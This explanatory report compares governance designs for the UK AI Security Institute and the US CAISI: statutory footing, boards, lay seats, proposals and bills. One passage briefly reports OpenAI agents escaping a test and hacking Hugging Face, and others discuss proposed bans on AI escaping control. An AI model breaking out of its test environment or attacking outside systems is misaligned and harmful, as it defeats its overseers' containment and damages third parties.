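UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has a chair, two executives and nine to twelve other members. *Schedule 9 United Kingdom Research and Innovation* requires the minister to "have regard to the desirability" of certain kinds of experience when appointing them. A minister who seriously considered that experience and then appointed people without it would probably have obeyed the law. The HFEA's schedule has a similar provision on hearing the views of both men and women, in the same paragraph as the strict limit on insiders. If an AI bill used this wording for members of the public, the minister would have to consider appointing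 them, but the board might still have none.

Ministers can also create lay seats by policy. They could advertise two places on an AISI board for people who have never worked in technology, and appoint the best applicants. This would be quicker than an Act and could work well under a minister who believed in it, but a later minister could change the criteria.

The British cases give different combinations of answers to the last three questions, even though all of them rest on Acts:

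| Arrangement | Separate legal body? | Governing board? | Seats reserved for people outside the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty or power given to a minister | No | No | No |
| Information Commissioner, until September 2026 | Yes, one person | No | No |
| Information Commission | Yes, several members | Yes | None in the official notes |
| ARIA | Yes, several members | Yes | No |
| HFEA | Yes, several members | Yes | Yes, more than half |

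In these cases, the board came from the decision to create a separate body with several members. Lay seats depend on a clause about who the members must be, or on a minister's appointment policy. If Parliament gave AISI the same legal form as ARIA, AISI would have a board, but campaigners would still have to argue for any lay seats on it.

### Getting approval for a new public body

Before a bill for a separate institute reached Parliament, ministers would have to agree that Britain needed another public body. The Cabinet Office has generally treated a new arm's-length body as a last resort. A department has to show that the work is necessary and that no existing organisation could reasonably do it. Since 2010 governments have also used three tests, at least one of which a body should pass:

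1. Does it do technical work that needs outside expertise?
2. Does the work have to be politically impartial, and be seen to be so?
3. Does the body have to establish facts independently of ministers?

AISI has a good case on all three tests. Its work is highly technical, and its results are more useful if nobody suspects a minister of softening them. Its case is especially good on the third test, because it mainly produces factual findings about what models can do.

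Even if a proposed body passes a test, a sceptical official could point out that AISI, as a directorate, already attracts good researchers and sent the prime minister an unwelcome letter in November. A separate body would need its own accounts, pay arrangements and board, and its supporters would have to show that independence was worth the cost. The strongest evidence would be a finding ministers had suppressed, but outsiders are least likely to see that kind of evidence.

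Governments also check whether existing bodies are still needed. The Department of Health's *Triennial Review of the HFEA*, which ministers announced in 2015, first examined whether the authority's functions were necessary. The HFEA still licenses clinics.

Recent governments have wanted fewer public bodies. In March 2025 Keir Starmer announced that he would abolish NHS England, which ran the health service at arm's length from ministers. The next month his government began a review of all arm's-length bodies, aiming to close or merge those that could not justify their existence, or bring their work back into departments. The UK Space Agency became part of DSIT a year later. One argument for these changes was that ministers should take direct responsibility for important decisions. The same argument can also be made for keeping AISI where it is.

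But ministers still create public bodies when they want them badly enough. Starmer's government set up GB Energy, and Burnham's brought the Information Commission into operation, although it replaced an existing regulator. AISI's supporters could similarly present a separate institute as a new legal form for an existing team. That might satisfy officials who are counting public bodies, but they could still ask why the institute needed a board.

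## British proposals to put the institute into law

In January 2025 the British government promised to put AISI into law. By early December 2026 it had not published a bill, so there is no draft text to show whether AISI would have a board or lay members. The main rival plans are policy papers and committee reports rather than draft laws, and most leave out details that an Act would have to settle, such as who appoints a board. They differ most on whether anyone should have legal power over AI companies and, if so, whether that should be AISI, a minister or a new regulator.

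### The government's promise

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Rough (2026) recounts in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing. The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. Both commitments concerned the companies rather than AISI.

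In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that DSIT wanted a bill to make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body.

The government put its promise in writing on 10 January 2025, when it answered a Commons committee's report on AI. Parliament published the answer as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The committee had written its report before the election and, according to Computer Weekly, had asked ministers to explain what would make them legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used in training. The previous government had already said in February 2024 that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems.

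In its answer, quoted in the law firm Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, the new government said that putting AISI on a statutory footing would strengthen its "role leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers" and its role in coordinating AI safety work between countries. *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives the same two reasons and adds that a consultation on binding rules for companies would follow "shortly". Ministers therefore planned to bind the companies by law, but expected AISI to keep working with them by agreement.

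Three days later, in its response to Matt Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government said it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". Clifford had recommended only that the government keep supporting AISI and expand its research, so ministers added the point about its legal status themselves. They gave spring 2025 as the delivery date for that entry in the response, which also covered AISI's funding and the consultation.

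A statutory *body* usually means an organisation created by an Act, like ARIA, whereas a statutory *footing* need not involve a new organisation. The January wording is therefore the closest the government came to promising a separate legal body. But it was one sentence in a long table, and it may have meant no more than the wording used three days earlier.

Neither the action plan entry nor the two law firms' summaries of the earlier response mention a board or lay members. Ministers could have kept their promise by copying the legal form of ARIA, which has a governing board, or that of the old Information Commissioner, who had none.

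### The Tony Blair Institute's technical body

The Tony Blair Institute published its plan in September 2024, when the government was still expected to introduce a bill within months. Its authors included academics from Oxford and a former adviser to the technology secretary. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed, although the paper notes that contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it.

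The authors want an Act to make AISI an independent technical body with "operational freedom and limited political control". AISI would have three main jobs:

- improving the science of testing and monitoring advanced models
- promoting international standards for safety tools and methods
- helping outside assessors to judge models and developers' safety practices

Companies would be responsible for showing that their systems were safe and legal, perhaps by paying private assessors to apply methods AISI had developed, so AISI would not have to test every model itself. AISI would also have a mandate to share what it learned with regulators and the public, within limits that protected trade secrets, and it would publish more about its funding and spending.

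The paper argues for keeping regulation outside AISI because AISI depends on developers' trust. A developer that gives AISI an unreleased model gets free advice on the model's weak safeguards. If AISI could fine the developer for those weaknesses, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every email its engineers sent to AISI, and the engineers might stop volunteering information.

The plan leaves enforcement mainly to existing regulators, and suggests that ministers could have temporary powers to penalise companies on the basis of AISI's evidence. AISI would monitor whether companies complied and publish what it found. This would weaken the separation the plan is meant to create, because a company that expects ministers to fine it over AISI's findings has almost as much reason to be guarded as if AISI issued the fine itself. The plan also raises the concern that ministers might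 use such powers politically, and accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI.

They cite the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. This government advisory unit was supposed to become independent but never did, which they think made it less effective. AISI has been in much the same position for the more than two years since they wrote.

The suggested model is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health and care data. The Guardian is independent of the health department by law and can issue guidance, but the data protection regulator handles enforcement. This matches the role proposed for AISI. But the Guardian is one person, so an Act that followed this model closely would give AISI independence without a board.

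The paper does not mention a board or lay members. It is reasonable to guess that the institute would have a board, because "independent arm's-length body" sounds most like a non-departmental public body, and DSIT said in 2026 that all of its bodies of that type had boards. The plan would not require a minister to appoint lay members to it.

### ControlAI's licensing authority

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI itself to become the regulator for advanced AI. Its brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, starts from warnings by scientists and AI company chiefs that advanced AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI notes that the government has already promised to make AISI a statutory body. But the government wanted a statute to support voluntary work, while ControlAI wants AISI to decide which companies may build advanced models.

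AISI would issue three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who would need it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers using more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model | A detailed plan for limiting risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are |
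| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Continued compliance, with automatic approval if the model gains no significant new abilities |

A data centre exactly at the compute limit would have to run non-stop for about three years to reach the training limit. The compute licence would therefore cover many facilities too small to train a leading model quickly on their own. One reason to set the limit so low is that a developer could otherwise split the work between several smaller data centres.

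Even below these limits, the regulator would ban anyone from building AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or escape from their test environment. ControlAI would also prohibit AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Companies already use AI to build their next models, so leading developers would have to give up much of how they now work.

The Tony Blair Institute is much more cautious about such details. It considers computing power an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is, and thinks putting a threshold into an Act would be premature. ControlAI would let a board change the thresholds, which avoids part of this problem.

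ControlAI's plan is unusual in including an "AI Security Board", which would set the thresholds for licences and could order a company to shut down a model. Because it would decide these matters rather than advise on them, it would be a governing board for them in the sense used here. But ControlAI does not state who would appoint the members, how many there would be, or whether they would also approve AISI's budget and choose its director. The new AISI's legal form is also unclear, because ControlAI describes it as both "independent" and "under" DSIT, which no longer exists.

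ControlAI does not mention lay members either. It proposes a separate Scientific Advisory Group to inform the board, so the board's members would not all need to be scientists. Ministers could appoint members of the public, or retired generals and judges. A lay member of this board would have far more power than one at the technical body that the Tony Blair Institute wants, because the board could shut down a product that millions of people were using.

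### Parliamentary committees and a separate regulator

Another option is to let AISI continue testing and create a regulator alongside it. Policy researchers proposed a separate regulator for frontier AI in 2025, and a committee of MPs and peers called for a new AI regulator in September 2026.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights set out its case in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report focuses less on frontier models than AISI does. Its examples include software that flags workers for disciplinary action, facial recognition in public places, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The committee found that people often don't know an AI system has affected them, and that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems.

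The committee wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. The bill would require approval before anyone could supply or use high-risk systems, and it would ban some uses. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the ban would extend to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that risked very serious harm, including by escaping human control. The committee's position on this is close to ControlAI's, although the committee argued from human rights law.

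In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a "single, independent AI oversight body" to enforce these rules. The body would have a statutory basis, write codes of practice, and be able to punish companies. The committee's report covers this regulator and AISI in separate sections, so the committee presumably sees them as two organisations.

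The announcement does not mention a board or lay members for the regulator, but the public could bring concerns about AI to it and respond to a consultation on exactly which uses to ban. If an algorithm had wrongly accused our bus driver of benefit fraud, the driver could do both, but other people would make the decisions.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee worked much faster. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). It published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later.

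In its summary of *Guardrails for growth*, the committee lists ten gaps in British law and policy. Besides the lack of legal powers of access, they include:

- no independent check on companies' safety claims
- no duty to report serious incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which could cover dangers that Parliament did not foresee when it wrote more specific rules.

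The MPs describe AISI as "not a regulator" and credit its success to voluntary cooperation and the people it has been able to hire, both of which they want to protect. This suggests they would rather add legal powers around AISI than turn it into the kind of licensing authority ControlAI wants. None of the ten gaps is about who governs AISI, so Parliament could fill them all and still leave it as a directorate.

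In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer also used the phrase "on a statutory footing", but for a set of AI principles rather than for AISI itself (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer also wanted businesses to have officers responsible for AI, and more public engagement. The peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which considers the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". A government could respond to that criticism with surveys and public meetings, without appointing lay members to a board.

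The table applies the four questions to the plans that would create a new body or change AISI's legal status.

| Plan | Act? | Separate legal body? | Governing board? | Reserved lay seats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, January 2025 | Yes | Implied by "statutory body" | No mention | No mention |
| Tony Blair Institute | Yes | Implied by "independent arm's-length body" | No mention | No mention |
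| ControlAI | Yes | Unclear | Yes, at least for licensing and shutdowns | No mention |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, for a new regulator | Yes | Implied by "independent" | No mention in its announcement | No mention in its announcement |

### What happened to the promise

The government had not introduced a bill by the end of spring 2025, and it does not appear to have held the consultation it had promised. In October 2026 Rough wrote that the government had still not introduced legislation on the companies building the most powerful models. It is unclear whether ministers ever formally dropped the plan to make AISI a statutory body.

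Ministers had stopped emphasising the proposal by May 2026. Westminster Brief reported that Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told MPs that to make sure AI was developed responsibly, the government was building expertise through AISI, encouraging a private industry that checks AI systems, and regulating AI at the point of use. Under that last policy, a medical regulator might deal with a faulty diagnostic tool in a hospital, but nobody would regulate the training of the model behind it. An MP immediately asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was enough.

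The question became more pressing in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her House of Commons letter of 4 September, in which she also challenged Matt Clifford's two jobs, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the incident or whether he was considering statutory requirements. She also asked what companies had to report when such incidents happened.

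Rough reported that the government responded to the summer's incidents by planning a team to deal with AI agents that got out of control, which Computer Weekly compared to first responders. Later in September, Narayan said that the risks had grown and that countries had to build up their defences, as Stan (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. Better defences would help against models from any country, including models whose developers ignore Britain, but AISI would still need to see new models early to know what to defend against.

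The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harm from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by mid-October. New protections may also come through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to compare the bill with what it heard about companies' testing and incident reporting. Neither measure replaces the promised change in AISI's status.

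Ministers had two months to reply to the human rights committee's report, which gave them an obvious chance to restate the government's plans. They missed the deadline and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. The campaign group then joined other organisations and experts in writing to the prime minister and Narayan to complain.

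The government stated its position most clearly on 6 December 2026, less than three weeks after *Guardrails for growth*, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, appeared on the BBC. His appearance followed a week of warnings about AI from MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He rejected mandatory outside testing of models before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), and defended the policy of leaving AI to each sector's regulators.

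### Whether a law would secure access or lose it

Reynolds argued that Britain is in a weak position to make demands. The most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* that Reynolds said it would be "counterproductive" if Britain passed a law and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. The Press Association's Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that he also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear.

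The business committee drew the opposite conclusion from AISI's dependence on foreign companies. Its MPs want AISI to have a legal right of access because it relies on the companies' goodwill.

Reynolds and the committee mean different kinds of access, and a law could improve one while damaging the other. The committee is mainly concerned with whether AISI's researchers can test a model before its release. Reynolds is concerned with whether British businesses, hospitals and the public can use it afterwards. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) describes his warning as one about access to technology developed overseas.

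If Parliament required developers to give AISI a model 30 days before selling it in Britain, companies could respond in different ways. One that already does this voluntarily would change nothing. Another might launch its model in America on the planned date and in Britain a month later, so AISI would get its test but British customers would have to wait. A third might decide that the British market doesn't justify the effort and not sell its model there. The law would then give AISI no right to see that model, and the company might also stop sharing models voluntarily.

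The two sides would mainly need to settle how many companies a legal duty to give early access would drive away. There is some reason to expect that few would leave. The leading developers have been giving AISI early access for years, so a similar legal duty would add little to their costs. They also get useful results from giving this access. A much more demanding law, with long delays or large fines, would be more likely to drive companies away.

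AISI's loss of access in September 2026, first through Anthropic's decision and then at the White House's request, supports both sides. AISI had no legal recourse in either case, which supports the committee. But a British Act would not have removed the pressure from the White House. A developer caught between a British testing law and a request from its own government would probably have kept its new model out of Britain until the American review was over, so British users might have had to wait along with AISI.

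The Tony Blair Institute similarly advised Britain in 2024 to be realistic about its negotiating power, because most AI development happens elsewhere. It argued that delaying a model only in Britain does little for safety. A criminal abroad could still use the model to attack a British hospital. The institute also feared that if Britain asked companies for very deep access, such as to their training data or the files that make up a model, other countries would demand the same, putting trade secrets at risk.

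One proposal aimed to reduce the burden on companies by having Britain accept safety tests done by other countries that had signed the same international declarations. A single test could then count in several countries, so developers would be less likely to avoid Britain. However, AISI would have to trust other institutes' results, and the American institute has had trouble keeping its work free of political pressure.

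A British law would also do little about models whose files anyone can download. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that most leading developers are outside Britain's legal reach. AISI can test such a model once it is public, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The committee therefore wants an international agreement as well as a British law. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the MPs have asked for evidence on how it could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Reynolds might well support this, since he said that AI development was not something "any one country" could pass a law for. Unlike him, the committee wants Parliament to act without waiting for other countries.

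Reynolds's objection applies to laws that place duties on companies. An Act that made AISI a separate body and gave it a board with two seats reserved for members of the public need not place any duties on companies. Anthropic would be as free to withhold a model as it is now. Companies might worry about who could see their confidential results, but Parliament could address that with secrecy rules.

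The government planned to deal with the rules for AI companies and the change in AISI's status together, so when the rules stalled, the change in status did too. Parliament could separate them by passing a short bill on AISI alone. The Tony Blair Institute suggested "AISI bill" as a possible name for a narrow law, though its version would also have put duties on developers.

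## American bills to write the center into law

Congress has gone further than Parliament because its members have drafted legislation. Four bills from 2026 would each give CAISI a basis in statute, but none would create a governing board for it.

Two senators from each party, led by the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in February. In April, Ted Lieu, a Democrat in the House, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a long bill that also covers deepfakes, whistleblowers and schools.

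In early June Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants a much larger budget for the center, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. About two weeks later Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a much shorter bill about the center alone. The House science committee replaced the bill's wording with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) before approving it. The details below come from that replacement text, to which the committee then made three additions.

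### One person in charge

| Bill | Clause that creates the center | Where it would sit | Who would head it | Money authorised | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Section 101 | NIST | Not stated; NIST's director sets it up | None in that section | No expiry in that section |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Section 101 | Not stated, but under NIST's director | NIST's director, or someone the director designates | $10 million for 2027 | 6 years |
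| Great American AI Act (draft) | Section 102 | Not stated; the Commerce Secretary sets it up | A director whom the Secretary appoints | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | 3 years |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Section 2 | NIST | A director whom the Secretary appoints, acting through an under secretary | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | 5 years |

Arvind Raman heads both NIST and the center. Lieu's bill would make that arrangement the default, but NIST's director could designate someone else to run the center. The Senate bill doesn't specify who would run it, so NIST's director could do so personally or hire someone.

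The committee's bill is slightly more detailed on the choice of director. It requires the Secretary to ensure that the person has the experience and qualifications for the job. But none of the clauses that create the center limits the reasons for dismissing its director, so the White House could probably still remove one as quickly as it removed Collin Burns.

An Act would still protect the center itself. All four American texts use "shall establish", which is stronger than the "may" in South Korea's law, though Lieu's bill applies this only if Congress has provided the money. While the Act was in force, an administration could not lawfully close the center or officially rename it. Each bill fixes a name, and none of those names contains the words "Super Intelligence".

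For three of the four bills, that protection would last only a few years. ARIA's Act prevents British ministers from dissolving the agency during its first ten years, whereas the Great American draft would end the center's legal basis after three years unless Congress renewed it. There is a reasonable case for an expiry date in a field that changes this fast, since it makes Congress review the law. But a director who wanted to publish an awkward finding in the third year would know that the center soon needed Congress to renew its legal basis.

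None of the bills makes the center a separate legal body. The Great American draft comes closest to taking it out of NIST, because the Secretary would "establish a center" without having to put it in any particular agency. The draft also lists working with NIST's laboratories among the director's duties, which suggests the center would be outside NIST. But the director would publish the new rules on NIST's website, so the drafters may not have decided whether the center would be part of NIST.

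The committee's bill keeps the center in NIST but allows the Secretary to study whether it should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department. That would give it a higher rank, and its director would have fewer people to report to. Congress has created separate legal bodies with boards, such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, but none of these four texts would make CAISI one.

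### Who could join a consortium

The Senate bill and Lieu's bill would both require NIST's director to set up a consortium. It would resemble the existing NIST AI Consortium but have a basis in statute.

Under the Senate bill, the members would be "stakeholders from academic or research communities, Federal laboratories, private industry", including companies of all sizes, and "civil society with expertise in matters relating to artificial intelligence". NIST's director would have to consult them at least once every three months and report to Congress each year on what they contributed. The bill would not require the director to follow their advice.

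The clause does not require members to be organisations, so an independent researcher might qualify. A bus driver probably would not, because the driver belongs to none of the first three groups and the civil society places are for people with expertise in AI. But NIST might keep its present rule that only legal entities can join, since the bill does not forbid it.

Lieu's bill is slightly more open. Its consortium would consist of stakeholders in matters such as the reliability and safety of AI, drawn from "academic or research communities, Federal laboratories, private industry, and civil society". This description doesn't mention expertise, so on a generous reading, a bus driver who had campaigned about self-driving buses could count as civil society. But NIST's director would choose the members and could choose nobody like that.

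Lieu's consortium would also have more input into the center's work, because one of its goals is to identify gaps in that work and recommend how to fill them. This makes it partly an advisory committee. It could tell the center, for example, that nobody was testing chatbots that give medical advice, but it could not order a test.

The Great American draft has no consortium, but it requires rules for forming expert panels that would advise the director on licensing private auditors. Each panel would cover one or more catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. The only criterion for membership is the word "expert", which would make it hard for a lay person to join.

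The committee's bill provides only for consultation. In the version of 16 June, the director had to consult AI developers before publishing any standards or guidelines, and no other group outside government had the same right. By 22 June the committee had replaced this with a broader but much weaker duty. The director would "seek to consult" private sector entities, including small businesses, academics and non-profit organisations, "as the Director determines appropriate".

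Two of the bills would let members of the public report problems. Under Lieu's bill, anyone could report a breach of the center's scientific integrity rules, confidentially and anonymously. For example, a center employee's friend could report hearing from the employee that a manager had changed a test result to please a company. The Great American draft would let members of the public report serious AI safety incidents. The director would have to review every such report from a developer, but "may" review those from the public.

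### Secrecy

A lay member is of little use without access to the center's results, and the bills tightly restrict access to information from companies. Under the Senate bill, only the company and the center may see material the company designates as confidential, so members of the consortium could not. If Congress added a board to this bill, it would have to make clear that board members counted as part of the center. Otherwise, they could not read the confidential details of the tests they oversaw.

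The House texts differ on how information from companies could be used. Under the Great American draft and the committee's bill, the center could not publish what a company had shared without that company's consent, and no government body could use it to regulate the company's related activity. Lieu's bill has a similar ban on regulatory use. Companies might share more freely on these terms, but a lay member who read about a dangerous fault in a company's records could not make it public, though they could still press the director to act.

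The committee's bill allows the director to publish any of the center's evaluations that the director thinks appropriate. This is a modest improvement on June 2026, when the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. A director could cite the clause to argue that Congress had given the decision to the center. But the director would have no duty to publish, and would still report to the officials who wanted the findings kept private. A board with the power to publish would be harder to pressure than the director.

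### Money and progress in Congress

The House Science Committee's bill has gone furthest. The committee approved it 29 to 0 in late June. Members had proposed seven amendments to the replacement text. The committee accepted three, on standards for AI agents, on research into how models reach their answers, and on tracking AI systems that do AI research. The sponsors of the other four withdrew them. Judging by the committee's summary, none of the seven was about a board, a consortium or members of the public.

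The argument was about money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called his bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it after admitting that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million, but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed the limit of 15 highly paid technical experts.

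An American Act that authorises money only permits Congress to spend it, so Congress would have to provide even the $100 million in a separate spending law. The Great American draft would partly avoid this by letting the center charge fees to large AI developers and to the auditors it licensed, and spend the income without waiting for Congress. The fees, which could not exceed the center's costs, would make it less dependent on politicians and more dependent on the companies, though a company could not refuse to pay because it disliked a finding.

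The other bills have moved less. The Senate bill was still in committee in the spring, and its last recorded step was a corrected reprint on 19 March, according to BillTrack50. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed it as "Introduced" in September. Lieu's bill was not among those the House science committee approved in June, although the committee approved bills on several of the same subjects, including AI education and a shared computing resource for researchers.

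Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that the bill was waiting for the House energy and commerce committee in September.

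That month some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In November members of both parties formed a group to work on AI safety legislation (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). None of the four texts appears to have become law by early December.

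Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Sponsors could move faster by attaching a bill to the annual defence law, which Congress nearly always passes. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 this way, and three of the four texts would amend that Act.

### The bills and the four questions

| Bill | Act? | Separate legal body? | Governing board? | Reserved lay seats? |
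|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Yes | No | No; a consortium that NIST's director must consult | No |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Yes, for 6 years | No | No; a consortium that can make recommendations | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, for 3 years | No | No; expert panels on auditors' licences | No |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Yes, for 5 years | No | No; consultation only | No |

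*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, presents the center as a partnership between government, business and academia that will write voluntary standards. NIST has always put one director in charge of work like that, and the bill's drafters followed the pattern. The sponsors do not seem to have considered a board and rejected it.

### Commissions and standards boards

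Some people outside Congress want a new body led by several members. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has proposed an AI Regulatory Commission.

American regulators have often taken this form. One example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which deals with unfair business practices. Its Act provides for five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They serve seven-year terms that end in different years, so a new president cannot normally replace them all at once, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The commissioners vote on the main decisions, so they are a governing board in the sense used here, although they are not called one.

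The party rule is a kind of reserved seat, but it doesn't require any lay members. A president could obey it by appointing three Republican lawyers and two Democratic ones. An AI commission set up on the same lines could have five members with very different political views who had all spent 20 years in technology policy. To guarantee a lay member, Congress would need to add a rule about the commissioners' backgrounds.

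Congress has written such a rule before. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a five-member board to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified public accountants. This limits insiders, as the rule for Britain's fertility authority does, and keeps the profession in a minority. But the Act also requires all the members to be "prominent individuals of integrity and reputation" who understand financial reporting, which would exclude the bus driver.

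Another proposal is an independent board to write standards for AI. One model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose seven full-time members decide how American companies must report their profits. They must cut ties with their previous employers when they join. The government's financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), recognises and enforces the board's standards. A similar AI board could decide how a developer must test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and leave CAISI to run some of the tests. Its members would vote, but a job like this attracts specialists, so Congress would have to reserve a seat for a lay member if it wanted one.

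### FINRA and its public members

A different group of proposals would have the AI industry pay for its own regulator, on the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. With few exceptions, brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for them, inspects their offices, and can fine them or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

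The idea may appeal to the current administration. Jay Clayton, the official who may let the AI industry set up its own standards body, is a former SEC chairman.

FINRA's board of governors must include people from outside the industry. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a body of this type to have at least one director who represents investors and the companies that issue shares, and who has no connection with a broker. FINRA's by-laws go further. They divide most of the governors into industry and public governors, and require more public governors than industry ones.

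This is stronger than anything in the four bills on CAISI, because it guarantees outsiders a majority over the industry on a governing board.

But a public governor is not quite a lay member. A public governor must not be an industry governor or have a material business relationship with a broker or with a body like FINRA. Under the by-laws, eligibility therefore depends mainly on who pays a person now or paid them recently, rather than on their knowledge or profession. A finance professor, a retired regulator or the former head of an insurance company can be a public governor, and people like these have tended to get the seats.

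The difference would matter a great deal in AI. If an AI industry regulator copied FINRA's rule, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most famous experts in the field, could take a public seat as long as he had no business ties to AI companies. Under the fertility authority's rule he would count as an insider, because he has worked on the technology. The bus driver could take a public seat under either rule, but would have to compete with Bengio for it under FINRA's.

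Who appoints the members also matters. A minister appoints the members of the fertility authority, while FINRA's board appoints its own public governors from a committee's nominees. A board that picks its own outsiders may prefer people it finds easy to work with. FINRA's rule therefore protects well against brokers outvoting everyone else but does little to prevent a board of people who all know each other.

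Campaigners who wanted lay seats on such a body could ask for a quota within the seats reserved for people without business ties to AI companies. If there were eleven such seats out of 21, for example, three could go to people who had never worked in technology, finance or government.

### The president's power to remove board members

In America, a board used to protect a public body partly because its members had job security. The FTC Act allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935.

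In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter. He wrote that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal in the FTC Act. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court sided with the president.

The president's case is that the Constitution gives him all executive power, and that if officials who use some of it can ignore him, voters have nobody to blame for what those officials do. Opponents argue that Congress created commissions so that some decisions would not change with each election. On that view, a commission whose members the president can fire at will is an ordinary department run by several people instead of one.

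For an AI commission like Sunstein's, the ruling means that Congress can still require five members, long terms and public votes, but probably cannot stop the president from dismissing commissioners because of how they vote. The commissioners will know he can do this even if he never does. For example, if three of them voted to delay the release of a popular model, the president could call the developer's complaint reasonable, dismiss all three the next morning and nominate replacements.

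The Supreme Court has suggested that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, may be a special case because of its unusual structure and history. A new AI commission would not have that history.

The ruling's effect on a board that only oversaw testing is less clear. In 2020 the Court recognised that Congress could sometimes protect lower-ranking officials who had narrow duties and did not make policy. A CAISI board that approved testing plans and published results, but had no power over companies, might fit that description. A board with less power could therefore be easier to protect, though the courts would have to decide how much of this exception survives.

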